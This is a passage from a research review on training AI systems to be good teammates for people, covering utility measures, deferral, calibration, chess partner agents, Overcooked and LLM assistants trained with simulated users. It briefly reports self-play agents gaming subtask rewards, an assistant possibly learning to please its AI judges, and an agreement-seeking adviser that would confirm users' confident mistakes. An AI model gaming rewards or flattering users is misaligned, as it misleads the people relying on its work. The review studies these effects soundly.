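Expected utility rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Counted utility fell in all eight comparisons on real data and rose only in three on artificial data. The copy formatted for AAAI, the conference that published the paper, has the same figures. In both versions, Bansal and colleagues report the linear Scenario1 result as 0.626 in the table but 0.606 in the text.

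In the FICO and reoffending results, every retrained classifier ended at 0.500, exactly what the person would score alone. The FICO classifier had learned to be uncertain about every case, so the person made every decision. Retraining was a small improvement by expected utility, because the original classifier scored below 0.5 and appeared to make the team worse than the person alone. But the original classifier had been useful by counted utility, and retraining removed that benefit.

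### Why the two utilities disagree

The measures give different results because they treat confidence differently. Suppose the classifier is 80% confident in a group of cases and gets 80% of them right. The person accepts the advice, since 0.8 is above the threshold. This is the right choice, because counted utility averages 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, more than the 0.5 the person would get from solving the cases themselves.

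Expected utility uses 2*p* − 1, where *p* is now the classifier's confidence in the true answer. At a confidence of 0.8, this gives 0.6 when the advice is right and −0.6 when it is wrong. The average is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is lower than the 0.5 for letting the person take over. Training can therefore raise expected utility by making the classifier less confident, so that the person takes over, even though this makes the team perform worse. With accurate confidences, this conflict affects every case where the classifier's confidence is between 0.75 and about 0.85.

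In cases like these, expected utility favours overconfidence as well as the accurate confidence that Bansal and colleagues say it encourages. If the classifier reported 100% confidence in the same cases and was still right in 80% of them, its expected utility would rise from 0.36 to 0.6. This is a problem because users are supposed to take the classifier's confidence at face value.

The researchers at first suspected that training was failing to find the best model. To check, they cut each dataset down to two features and searched exhaustively for the best linear classifier. Expected utility rose on all six datasets, but counted utility still fell on five. They concluded that the cause was a mismatch between the two measures, a known problem in machine learning.

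They also searched directly for the classifier with the highest counted utility. On new data it beat the log-loss classifier by 0.007 on reoffending and 0.005 on MIMIC, but did slightly worse on FICO and German credit, where it had overfitted. These gains are very small, even though the search can't get stuck in a local optimum. An earlier draft, *Optimizing AI for Teamwork* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), used a logarithmic version of the loss and found improvements of between roughly zero and 0.018 on the real datasets. Where there was no gain, the retrained classifier made the same predictions as the original. The draft says this may be because there was nothing to gain or because the training method couldn't find the improvement.

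So the model proves that the most accurate AI can be a worse teammate, but the tests on these four datasets give little reason to think that using the most accurate AI made teams perform much worse. In the abstract on the conference's website, Bansal and colleagues answer the question in their title with a suitably cautious "not necessarily", whereas the preprint has "No".

Changing the assumptions about the person mattered more. On MIMIC, retraining raised expected utility by 0.066 when the person was always right and by 0.127 when they were right 80% of the time. A less skilled person accepts more advice, which gives the AI more opportunity to help. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 5 removed the gain on MIMIC but increased the gain on German credit from zero to 0.118. These figures are for expected utility only, so they don't show that real decisions would improve.

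### What the theory guarantees

Let *m*₁ be the most accurate model that a developer could build from a given set of options, and *m*₂ the one with the highest team utility when working with operator *h*. Since *m*₁ is one of the options,

*U*(*h*, *m*₂) ≥ *U*(*h*, *m*₁)

Almost by definition, the team-optimal model can never be worse for the team than another model. But this holds only if the developer finds the best model, uses the utility that the team actually cares about, and describes the operator correctly, all of which are hard to do. Bansal and colleagues' retraining did not meet the second condition when judged by counted utility.

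When the AI gives advice, the possible gain from an operator-aware model shrinks as the AI's error rate falls. Suppose *m*₁ makes errors at rate *e* and its confidences are accurate. A rational operator does at least as well as someone who accepts all its advice, whose utility is 1 − (1 + β)*e*. No team can score above 1, so the operator-aware model's advantage is at most (1 + β)*e*. With β = 1 and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 0.02 per case. With β = 50, meaning an error subtracts 50 times as much utility as a correct decision adds, the limit at the same error rate is 0.51, so an operator-aware model could still improve the team's results considerably even when *m*₁ is very accurate.

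The AI's confidence scores also have to be nearly perfect. The log-loss network on Scenario1 was 100% accurate, yet the team's counted utility was only 0.854. The network's confidence was below the threshold in about 29% of cases, so the person did work the AI had already done correctly.

An AI adviser's accuracy limits how badly the team can perform, because the person can simply accept its answer. Joint action has no such limit because a person acting alongside an AI doesn't have that option. For example, robots that swerve to avoid each other flawlessly can still hit a person.

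### When the operator model is wrong

During training, a developer has only a description of the operator, *ĥ*. Even if *m*₂ is the best model for *ĥ*, it may be worse than *m*₁ for the real operator.

Models A and B show how this could happen. The developer chooses B on the assumption that the person will solve every uncertain case. If the person instead accepts a share *t* of the uncertain advice, team utility is 74 − 4*t* with A and 80 − 12.5*t* with B. Utility falls faster with B because its uncertain answers are so poor, but B remains the better choice until *t* reaches about 0.71. If the person accepts everything, the team scores 70 with A and 67.5 with B, so the developer would have done better to ignore the operator and choose A.

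Random behaviour harms team performance less than consistent over-reliance does. In an appendix to the draft, Bansal and colleagues consider a person who sometimes chooses at random whether to accept the AI's answer or solve the problem themselves. Model B would keep its lead over model A until the person chose this way in about 83% of cases. Choosing at random also has one benefit, because the person will occasionally check a confident answer that turns out to be wrong.

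More generally, suppose the developer's estimate of team utility is off by at most δ for every model. Then

*U*(*h*, *m*₂) ≥ *U*(*ĥ*, *m*₂) − δ ≥ *U*(*ĥ*, *m*₁) − δ ≥ *U*(*h*, *m*₁) − 2δ

The operator-aware model can be worse by as much as 2δ, so the errors in an operator model have to be small compared with the gain the developer hopes for. In the main comparison above, the largest gain in expected utility on real data was 0.066, so estimates that were off by 0.033 could cancel it. Errors can matter even more in joint action. In Carroll and colleagues' simulations, a planning algorithm did well with an exact model of its partner but got stuck in loops with an inexact one.

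The advice model also assumes that people stop thinking once the AI is confident enough. Bansal and colleagues warn that this would be dangerous in practice, because a system with a good record can fail when conditions change. An AI trained for operators who behave this way would not help them stay alert.

### Dividing the cases

In the advice model, the person decides whether to rely on the AI. In learning to defer, the system decides, and sends each case either to the AI or to the person. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, set out the best possible rule when all errors are equally bad. For a case with features *x*, the system should defer if

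P(person is correct | *x*) > max P(answer | *x*)

The right-hand side is the probability that the most likely answer is correct. A person can sometimes beat the best prediction from *x* because they may have information that the system lacks, such as years of contact with a patient. Content moderation often works this way, with software removing obviously prohibited posts and people judging the ambiguous ones.

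Learning to complement goes further and trains the AI to be strong where the person is weak. For example, a person might be 95% accurate on 50 routine cases and 60% accurate on 50 unusual ones. One AI is 85% accurate on both kinds. Another is 70% accurate on routine cases and 95% on unusual ones, for an average of 82.5%. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would choose the first AI. But if the person handles the routine cases and the AI handles the unusual ones, the team is 90% accurate with the first AI and 95% accurate with the second.

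Unlike the earlier example with models A and B, this example involves more correct decisions as well as less effort. It assumes that somebody can tell the two kinds of case apart and that the person cannot influence which cases they receive. Bansal and colleagues point out that people working with a deferring system will still form their own views about when to trust it, so methods for modelling reliance remain useful.

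### Goals that only the person knows

So far, the AI's developer has known what counts as success. In an assistance game, the person and the AI share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. Both receive

*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ)

where *s* is the situation, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the actions of the human and the AI, and θ describes what the person wants. The AI has to infer θ from the person's behaviour while also helping. A task-only objective isn't possible here, because the task is whatever the person has in mind.

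The AI still needs an accurate model of its operator because the same action can be evidence of different goals. A customer who takes the nearest sandwich might like it or might be in a hurry. An AI that assumes the customer chose carefully would infer that they like the sandwich and keep ordering it.

Assistance games are very hard to solve computationally, so researchers usually study half of the problem at a time. Overcooked covers only coordination, because the program is given the value of a soup, 20 points, from the start.

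### Complementing people without losing their trust

An AI that is strong where people are weak may have trouble getting them to listen. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, model a person who follows their own judgement whenever they feel sure. When unsure, they accept the AI's advice with probability *r*, which depends on how often the AI agrees with them in the cases where they feel sure:

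*r* = 1 − (share of confident cases in which the AI disagrees)

The team's error rate on the unsure cases is therefore *r* times the AI's error rate plus (1 − *r*) times the person's. Suppose the person is wrong in 40% of unsure cases. If an AI is wrong in only 10% of them but disagrees with the person in half of the confident cases, the person accepts its advice half the time, and the team is wrong in 25% of unsure cases. If a weaker AI is wrong in 15% of unsure cases but disagrees in only 20% of the confident ones, the person accepts its advice 80% of the time, and the team is wrong in 20% of unsure cases.

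This is another way a better adviser can make a worse team, and it doesn't depend on how burdensome effort is. Amin and colleagues use a simulated admissions committee to show how the conflict arises. The committee feels confident about privileged applicants, for whom test scores are the better predictor, but not about underprivileged applicants, for whom school grades are. A simple AI that must use one set of weights for everyone can match the committee on the privileged applicants or help it with the underprivileged ones, but can't do both well.

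They also prove a lower bound on the price of agreement. Let *T* be the increase in the AI's loss on unsure cases for each unit by which training reduces its disagreement on confident ones. Then

*T* ≥ (*C*/κ) × (*d*꜀/*d*ₐ) × (−cos φ)

Here *d*ₐ and *d*꜀ are the distances, measured in the model's parameters, from the current AI to the one that agrees best and to the one that complements best. φ is the angle between the gradients of the two losses, and the bound is positive when they point in opposing directions. *C* compares how sharply the losses curve. κ is 2α − 1, where α is the person's accuracy in confident cases. As the AI approaches the model that agrees best, *d*ₐ shrinks towards zero and the bound grows without limit. The bound is twice as high when the person's confident judgements are 75% accurate as when they are always right.

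Amin and colleagues conclude that one model is not enough and propose two, one trained to agree with people and the other trained to be right where people are unsure. For each case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident. But the two models and the rule for choosing between them also form a single, larger system that takes in a case and gives advice. The proof therefore rules out only a simple model that can't behave differently in different kinds of case. That limitation also caused the conflict in Bansal and colleagues' straight-line example.

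They tested the idea on photographs of five everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and five dog breeds, which people often confuse. They simulated the human decisions from 4,644 labels that real people had given to 500 of the images. The simulated people were 65.1% accurate alone.

| AI system | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
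| Trained to complement | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, more confident one advises | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The clearest comparison is between the AI trained for its own accuracy and the single model trained for the team. The team-trained model was about 5 percentage points less accurate alone, but its team was 1.8 points more accurate. The two-model system's 6-point lead is harder to interpret because that system was also by far the most accurate alone, so a developer with a task-only objective would have chosen it too. Its team also did worse than the system would have done without the person.

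The simulated people also followed the reliance rule that Amin and colleagues had used to design the training. The results therefore show what a developer could gain from an accurate model of the operator, but they don't test whether this model is accurate.

If the model is right, the AI's best strategy when a person feels sure is to agree with them, even when they are wrong. The person never takes advice in those cases, so the AI's answer can only gain or lose their trust. Agreeing would maximise the team's score in the model, but it would also confirm people's confident mistakes and remove a warning they might eventually have heeded.

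### Confidence that both members can use

All these methods rely on the AI's confidence being calibrated, which means, for example, that the AI is right in 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% confidence. However, calibration is always relative to some grouping of cases. If one in ten of a hospital's patients falls ill, a doctor who tells every patient that they have a 10% risk is calibrated for the hospital as a whole, but the figure is no use to an individual. Estimates that are right for each combination of age and symptoms are calibrated on a much finer grouping.

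Nalisnick and colleagues studied whether a team stays calibrated when the person and the AI are each calibrated on their own grouping. They first looked at systems that combine the two predictions into one. Under their assumptions, the combined prediction can stay calibrated on the AI's grouping but not on the person's. The AI supplies a full set of probabilities, but the person supplies only an answer, with no indication of how sure they were. In a simulation, the combined predictor had no calibration error on the AI's groups, but its average error on the person's groups was 9 percentage points when the person and the AI had overlapping information and 14 points when their information was independent.

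One popular method multiplies the AI's probability for each answer by the chance that the person would have given their response if that answer were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, the person's response and the AI's are independent. Suppose the AI gives 80% to one of two answers, and a person who is 80% accurate on both agrees. The combined probability is

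(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

That is correct if the person noticed something the AI didn't use. But if the AI had already made perfect use of everything the person saw, the method has counted the same evidence twice, and the true probability is still 0.80.

Improving an AI's calibration, meaning how accurate its confidence is, can also harm the team. Nalisnick and colleagues combined 28,997 image classifications by 145 people with the predictions of a classifier whose calibration they varied. This didn't change which answer the classifier ranked first, so its own accuracy stayed the same. The best-calibrated version never produced the best combined predictions. They then repeated the test on photographs of skin lesions with simulated people. Better calibration improved the team when the simulated person saw only the patient's age, sex and the location of the lesion, which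 the AI did not see. But when both used the same image, the combined accuracy was highest with the worst-calibrated AI. A developer therefore can't tell whether better calibration will help the team without finding out what the operator knows.

Showing calibrated confidence to the person who makes the final decision has a similar limitation. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a proof by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez that calibration on the AI's own information isn't enough if the person has more information. They argue that the AI's confidence should also be accurate within each level of the person's own confidence. Otherwise, when the AI reports 80% confidence, its answer might have a 90% chance of being right if the person already leans toward it and a 60% chance if they doubt it.

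In systems that assign each case to either a person or the AI, the difficulty shifts to the router, the component that makes the assignment. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the router makes the best possible choices only if its own estimates are fine enough to separate the cases where the person is better from those where the AI is. The more specialised the person's expertise, the finer those estimates must be. In the extreme, the router would need so much of the person's knowledge that it could make the predictions itself.

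If the person has information that isn't available to the router, some loss is unavoidable. For example, suppose a doctor is right 95% of the time about patients they know well and 65% of the time about strangers, with equal numbers of each, and an AI is right 85% of the time about both. The best division of cases would be 90% accurate. But a router with no data on which patients the doctor knows can use only the doctor's average accuracy of 80%, so it sends every case to the AI and gets 85%. Training the router on more cases wouldn't help, but letting the doctor claim the patients they know would.

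## Training experiments tested on simulated partners

Training experiments test whether an operator-aware objective helps a team, at least when the operator is simulated. Researchers change the AI's reward or its training partner, then test each version on the same task with simulated partners. In an early example, Carroll and colleagues found that Overcooked agents scored higher with a human proxy if they had trained with one.

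Simulated partners make these experiments inexpensive and precise. In a game that ends in a win, a draw or a loss, the standard error of a team's average score over *n* games is at most 0.5/√*n*. Programs can play 10,000 games in a few days, which reduces the standard error to at most half a percentage point. But the standard error reflects only chance variation, so playing more games won't reveal whether people would play differently from the program.

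### Chess with a weak partner

Chess is a good domain for studying the drawbacks of a task-only objective because engines trained on one clearly play very well. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such an engine is also a good teammate for a weak player, using two games in which a strong and a weak player share control of the same pieces.

In tag team, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak player makes it, and the two can't consult each other. In hand and brain, the strong player (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player (the hand) decides which knight to move and where. People also play hand and brain, and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that as the brain he often makes objectively worse choices because they suit a weaker hand.

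The weak player was Maia 1100, which stood in for a human. Its developers trained it to predict the moves of people rated 1100 on the website Lichess, who are better than only about 20% of players there. The standard strong player was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. Leela learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any human.

Leela might be a poor partner for the same reason as the AI in Carroll and colleagues' small cooperative game, which planned for a partner that played perfectly. Leela plans for a partner that plays as it does, so it may choose a sacrifice with a follow-up that Maia can't find, even if a quieter move would be better for the team.

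### Three agents that account for the partner

Hamade and colleagues built three alternatives to Leela. One, the tree agent, uses Maia to search through possible continuations, relying on its predictions of which moves will follow and how good each position is. The tree agent contains nothing from Leela, and its search models every player as playing roughly like Maia.

The expector agent calculates what the coin tosses might lead to. In tag team, it takes the five most promising moves and considers who might make the next two moves, one for each side. Each could come from a weak player (W) or a strong one (S), so there are four equally likely cases. If *w* is the chance of winning after move *m* in a given case, the agent picks the move with the highest value of

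¼ × [*w*(*m*, WW) + *w*(*m*, WS) + *w*(*m*, SW) + *w*(*m*, SS)]

In hand and brain, the expector picks the type of piece that gives the best average result over the moves Maia might make with that piece. It needs no training, but it needs working copies of the other players.

The attuned agent is Leela with extra training. The researchers had two teams, each made up of Leela and Maia, play 10,000 games against each other, and used these games to adjust Leela's network. This training taught the attuned agent what happens when Maia may interfere, whereas Leela had learned what usually happens when it continues the game itself.

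Each agent then led a team with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia. The score is the share of points won, with a draw counting as half, so 50% means the teams are equally good. The last column gives the agent's score against Leela in ordinary chess, without partners.

| Team leader | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 55–56.5% | 14.0% |
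| Attuned | 55.0% | 55–56% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

The ranges reflect slight differences between the paper's tables. All three partner-aware agents beat Leela's team in both games but lost heavily to Leela one-on-one. The most striking case is the tree agent, which almost never takes a point from Leela in ordinary chess but scored 60% in hand and brain.

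These results rule out the possibility that the new agents were simply stronger players. Replacing Leela with a weaker leader is not enough to help Maia. When Maia led a team with another Maia, the team lost badly (bottom row of the table), so a leader needs both strength and some allowance for its partner.

Only the attuned agent's result comes close to comparing two training objectives, because the agent started as Leela and differs mainly in its extra training with Maia on the team. Its advantage in tag team was modest, at five points above an even score, but repeatable, with eight separate training runs scoring between 53.5% and 56.0%. The expector's much higher score shows how useful exact models of all the other players can be, but no developer has an exact model of a real user, and the expector also needs far more computation for each move.

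Hamade and colleagues also adjusted how much chess strength the attuned agent gave up. In one variant, they stopped it from learning to imitate Maia's moves and used more training games. It scored 36.5% against Leela in ordinary chess, but only 52% in tag team.

### Helping a partner or tricking an opponent

To find the source of the expector's advantage, the researchers used Leela's evaluations to measure how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning. In tag team, the expector's own moves reduced it by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But the expector's partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21, though both partners were the same program, Maia. The expector lost 0.21 points more per move than Leela in its own play, but its partner lost 0.84 points less than Leela's, a difference four times as large.

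An agent can create that difference by helping its own partner, for example by leaving it a position where good moves are easy to find, or by tricking the weak player on the other side into a mistake. Hamade and colleagues built a version of the expector that could only trick, which scored 62.5%, and one that could only help, which scored 57.0%.

A doctor and a diagnostic program have no weak opponent to exploit, so for teams outside chess, the helping version's seven-point advantage is a better guide to how much partner-awareness might help than the full expector's 16.5 points.

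In hand and brain, the tree agent had the highest score but may not have helped its partner. The hand's moves were about 0.2 points worse under its direction than the moves Maia would have chosen if the brain had left it alone, whereas they were about 0.3 points better under the expector's. The tree agent's advantage seems to have come from the opponents' mistakes. After it steered its hand away from the move the hand would have chosen, the other team lost 4.8 points on its reply, compared with 3.8 after Leela did the same.

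In tag team, the attuned agent did not measurably help its partner in the short term either. It mostly helped indirectly, by steering the game into positions where its team's Maia did better many moves later.

### Partners who differ from the model

So far, each agent had played only with the partner it was built for. Hamade and colleagues next paired the agents with Maia 1900, which imitates much better players. With this partner, agents built for Maia 1100 lost to Leela's team in three of six comparisons. The attuned agent fell to 37.5% in hand and brain. But agents built for Maia 1900 beat Leela's team in all six comparisons when they played with the weaker Maia. The researchers suspect that agents built for weak players take more risks to set traps, which backfire when a stronger player doesn't fall for them.

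The weak partner's style of play mattered as well as its skill. The researchers weakened Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, until it was about as good as Maia 1100, but its mistakes were very different from a person's. When it replaced Maia as the weak player, the expector and the attuned agent each scored 44%, so a team would have done better with Leela, which ignores its partner.

A more encouraging test used models of 23 individual Lichess players, with ratings from 1400 to 1900. The expector didn't have these models, so it assumed that each partner was a typical player with about the same rating. Its median score was 53.3%. It had a statistically clear advantage with 18 of the 23 partners, and the results for the other five were inconclusive. A rough description of the operator therefore helped, but by about three points instead of 16.5.

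No person played in any of these games. The models of individuals copy the moves people make, but a real player might work out a strange partner's plan after a few games, or become confused and annoyed. The study shows convincingly that an AI can be strong at a task without being a good partner, but the size of that gap with human partners remains unknown.

### Cooks who know only one job

In chess, the partner-aware agents played with weak players of a kind known in advance, but an agent for the public must cope with many kinds of partner. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tries to prepare agents for this by training them with a varied group of partners. An LLM writes descriptions of different players, such as a cook who specialises in carrying onions to the pot, and turns each description into a program. A second AI system watches each program play and checks whether it behaves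 as described. The agent then trains with the finished programs, playing more often with those that are difficult for it.

The researchers compared this agent with one they call "Self-Play", although only that agent's four training partners had trained with copies of themselves. Both agents then played Overcooked with four hand-written test partners that neither had trained with. In this version of the game, a player has to start the pot once the onions are in it, and players earn points for subtasks as well as deliveries. The figures are averages per game.

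| Test partner | Self-play: onions loaded, soups served | PopGen: onions loaded, soups served | Team reward, self-play and PopGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads onions and starts the pot | 0, 5.6 | 0.2, 8.1 | 242 and 341 |
| Only loads onions | 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.7 | 12 and 36 |
| Fetches dishes and serves | 0, 0 | 5.2, 0 | 0 and 53 |
| Waits for soup and serves | 0, 0 | 5.2, 0 | 0 and 53 |

The self-play agent did only the later steps of collecting dishes, filling them and serving. This helped when its partner handled the onions and the pot. When its partner loaded onions but never started the pot, the agent didn't start it either, and fetched a dish about 22 times per game. With either of the two partners who were already serving, it did almost nothing, and the team scored zero. The PopGen agent loaded onions for the partners who served, and served for the partner who cooked.

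The self-play agent's reward was the team's reward throughout, and its habits came from its training partners. Fetching and loading onions made up 80% of what those partners did, so the agent never had to learn these jobs.

However, the self-play partners were also bad at Overcooked. When Teiletche and colleagues paired each of 20 self-play programs with a copy of itself, serving made up 0% of each pair's recorded actions, after rounding. The programs had apparently learned to collect points for subtasks without finishing the job. A better-trained group would have been a fairer comparison. The test may also favour PopGen because both its training partners and the test partners were scripts with a fixed style, although the researchers wrote the test partners without an LLM and kept them out of PopGen's instructions.

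CoMeDi, a rival method that trains agents with partners chosen for their incompatible habits, did better than PopGen with the two serving partners, scoring 141 and 112 where PopGen scored 53. Averaged over all four partners, PopGen scored 121 and CoMeDi 86, but results varied so much between training runs that the ranges overlap.

The clearest finding is that agents did better with difficult test partners when their training partners had more varied styles. Teiletche and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed and changed the number of styles among the training partners. With one or two styles, every agent failed completely with at least one test partner, whereas with three or more, the average score with the most difficult partner rose to as much as 39. The styles were not based on records of human play, so the improvement doesn't depend on resemblance to people. The result fits Gessler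 and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar situations cause most failures between separately trained Overcooked agents.

### Rewarding an assistant for sparing its user

Developers can reward language-model agents for asking their partners good questions as well as for finishing the task. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this for two tasks: finding the code that needs changing to fix a bug, and answering hard research questions by searching a collection of documents.

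They first had an LLM rewrite each precise request as a vague one. Another LLM, GPT-5-Nano, played the user. It could see the precise request, and it had one of 20 preferences about how the agent should communicate, such as asking no questions or using a particular data format. The agent saw only the vague request, but could ask the simulated user for details. Its reward, which the researchers call PPP, has three parts:

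*R* = *R*(productivity) + *R*(proactivity) + *R*(personalisation)

Productivity is success at the task. Proactivity depends on how much effort the agent's questions demand of the user:

- An easy question is one the user can answer from the precise request. If all the agent's questions are easy, it gains 0.05.
- A medium question asks for something the user doesn't know, and costs 0.1.
- A hard question makes the user do extra work, such as reading the code, and costs 0.5.

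Personalisation adds 0.05 if the agent fully respects the user's preference and subtracts points for violations. For example, an agent that scores 0.8 on the task, asks one hard question and respects the preference gets 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.35. An agent that scores only 0.6 but asks easy questions and respects the preference gets 0.6 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.7. The training procedure limits the total to between 0 and 1, so the bonuses can't raise a perfect task score any higher, though hard questions can still lower it.

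Sun and colleagues trained the same 36-billion-parameter model with the full reward and with only the productivity part. This is close to a direct comparison of an operator-aware and a task-only objective. In the table, "effort" is the percentage of sessions that were easy on the user. A wrong answer given without asking any questions counts against this score. "Preference" is the percentage that followed the user's wishes among sessions in which the agent asked at least one question.

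| Model | Bug location: task, effort, preference | Research: task, effort, preference |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6, 43.7, 69.1 | 18.2, 37.6, 64.8 |
| Productivity reward only | 56.8, 42.5, 57.4 | 25.5, 39.6, 48.2 |
| Full PPP reward | 56.3, 75.6, 89.3 | 26.6, 47.7, 76.9 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 55.8, 36.6, 13.0 | 22.5, 43.2, 71.4 |

The two rewards led to nearly the same task scores. The model with the task-only reward scored half a point higher on bug location, and the model with the full reward scored about one point higher on research, though on only 100 questions. The task-only reward therefore did no harm here if team performance means the quality of the finished work, but it did considerable harm if team performance also includes the user's time and wishes. Bansal and colleagues' theoretical example showed the same pattern, since the operator-aware model saved effort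 but did not produce more correct decisions.

The model with the full reward did better on effort and preferences, as expected, since it trained on both. The middle row is more informative. Training for productivity alone made the model worse at following preferences than it had been before training, by about 12 points in one task and 17 in the other. In a related test, the researchers removed only the personalisation reward, and compliance with a request for one data format fell from almost 100% to about 30% during training. When they removed only the proactivity reward, the agent asked more and more medium and hard questions, leaving the user work that it could have done itself.

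The productivity-only agent also trained with a simulated user who would answer its questions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reward, not the effect of having a partner in training. An agent trained without a simulated user might have done worse.

### Trying the trained assistant on people

Sun and colleagues also recruited 33 people with programming experience, who worked through 100 software problems with each of three agents. They rated the PPP agent 3.75 overall, the same model before training 3.45, and GPT-5 3.79. The PPP agent resolved 71% of the problems, the untrained model 70%, and GPT-5 85%. Training therefore improved people's ratings but barely changed how many problems were resolved. None of the three agents was trained on the productivity reward alone, so the study can't show whether people would notice the difference between the two objectives.

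The PPP agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with about 35% for the other two agents. Participants thought the number of questions was about right 79% of the time, though some complained of generic questions, or of agents that repeated themselves when a detail wasn't available. The PPP agent also asked more hard questions than the other two, despite being penalized heavily for them in training. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to a mismatch between the effort that simulated users report and the effort real people experience.

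The participants also had information that a typical user with a vague request lacks. They could see the full problem description and the correct solution while they talked to the agent.

### CollabLLM and UserRL

Two other methods train language models with simulated users, but they reward different things. According to Sun and colleagues, CollabLLM, which appeared earlier in 2025, rewards task success and engagement with the user in mathematics, coding and document editing. It doesn't reward adapting to individual preferences, and its models don't use outside tools. UserRL covers conversation, customer-service tasks and search, and its models use tools. Sun and colleagues classify its reward as productivity only, because the user mainly supplies information.

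*UserRL* (2025) gives more detail on how to turn a user's reactions into a reward. It trains models in eight environments where a simulated user gives feedback after every turn. Giving the whole conversation one score worked better than crediting each turn separately. The models also needed to study examples of good conversations before they could benefit from practice with simulated users. The trained models worked well with other simulated users and, "in certain evaluations", with real ones.

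The three methods show that "operator-aware" can mean very different things. An agent might be rewarded for obtaining information from the user, keeping the user engaged, or disturbing the user as little as possible. These goals can conflict, since PPP penalises questions that take work to answer, while a reward for engagement could encourage them. A developer who chooses the wrong goal could produce an assistant that suits its users less than one trained only on the task.

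### Whether simulated users resemble real ones

All these results depend on the simulated user. Zhou and colleagues found that their simulated customers were more cooperative than real ones, and that simulators lack genuine uncertainty. PPP's simulated user has a similar advantage over a real one, because it can look up the precise request whenever the agent asks. Sun and colleagues tested their agent with four other LLMs in the user's role, and its task score stayed between 54.7 and 58.1. But because these users were all LLMs playing the same part, the test provides little evidence of how the agent would perform with people.

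A direct way to judge a simulator is to train an assistant with it and see whether people like the result. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did this with several simulators in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They changed only the simulated user, keeping the starting model, reward and training method the same.

The basic simulator was an LLM with a goal and instructions to act like a person. Suh and colleagues count CollabLLM, PPP and UserRL among the many projects that have used role-playing LLMs. A second version began each conversation with a real user's opening message, and a third also had a personality, such as impatience. The researchers instead trained the fourth simulator on users' messages from a large collection of real chatbot conversations, so that it learned to write as users do.

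They tested the resulting assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult user requests, each with its own checklist. They also recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. Participants chose the better reply at every turn, for at least five turns. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original one.

| Simulated user in training | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people |
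|---|---|---|
| Role-playing LLM | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing LLM with real opening messages | 59.9% | not tested |
| The same, with personalities | 61.3% | not tested |
| LLM trained on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

People had no detectable preference for the assistant trained with the basic role-player over the original. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator to the original, and chose it over the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time. Those two assistants differed only in their training partner, so the result supports the idea that a poor partner model makes an assistant less useful to people. However, the advantage is moderate, and the study measured preference, not the quality of the finished text.

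The results also show that testing an assistant with its training partner can be misleading. AI judges gave the assistant trained with the basic role-player 88.5 out of 100 when it talked to that role-player, up from 68.5 before training. With the more realistic simulator, the same assistant scored 72.9, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5. The score of 72.9 was still 12 points higher than the original assistant's score with the realistic simulator, but people saw no improvement. The same judges supplied the training reward, so the assistant may partly have learned to produce answers that these judges score highly.

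When Suh and colleagues replaced the LLM playing the user with newer and larger models, the assistants didn't improve by a statistically clear margin. They did improve when the researchers enlarged the simulator trained on real messages. A more capable LLM probably writes more fluently without becoming more like a typical user. The largest model they tried had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show how today's best models would do.

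These findings don't necessarily apply to PPP's work on software. On WildBench, the choice of simulator made a large difference in creative writing and role-play, but no statistically clear difference in mathematics or coding. Those tasks tend to have a right answer, and whether the assistant finds it depends largely on its own ability. A developer of a coding agent may therefore lose less by using an unrealistic simulated user, at least when the request is clear from the start.

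A simulator based on real conversations can also go out of date. The people in the training data were responding to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Suh and colleagues checked for this with another simulator, built from conversations in a different period with different models. The assistant trained with the original realistic simulator still did best, with 82.8 points against 76.8 for the runner-up. But training changes how an assistant behaves, and a simulator built only from conversations with older assistants may mispredict how people would respond to the new one.

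## Experiments with people in cooperative games

Overcooked is simple enough that researchers can train an agent from scratch, then have strangers play with it online for a few minutes. Since 2019, several groups have done this with agents that differed mainly in their training. They agree that plain self-play in one or a few kitchens produces a poor partner for people. Carroll and colleagues attributed this to training that leaves out real human behaviour. Later experiments suggest that the cause may instead be too little variety in training.

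### Five kitchens and 60 players

Carroll and colleagues also tested a population agent, alongside the self-play agent and the one trained with a human proxy. It trained in a group of three, and the researchers regularly replaced the weakest member with an altered copy of the best. Before building the proxies, they discarded recordings of pairs who earned less than roughly what one person could alone, which left 12 to 17 games for each of the five kitchens.

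In most kitchens, the proxy-trained agent started training in self-play, because agents that trained with the proxy from the start tended to rely on it to score and never learned to play well themselves.

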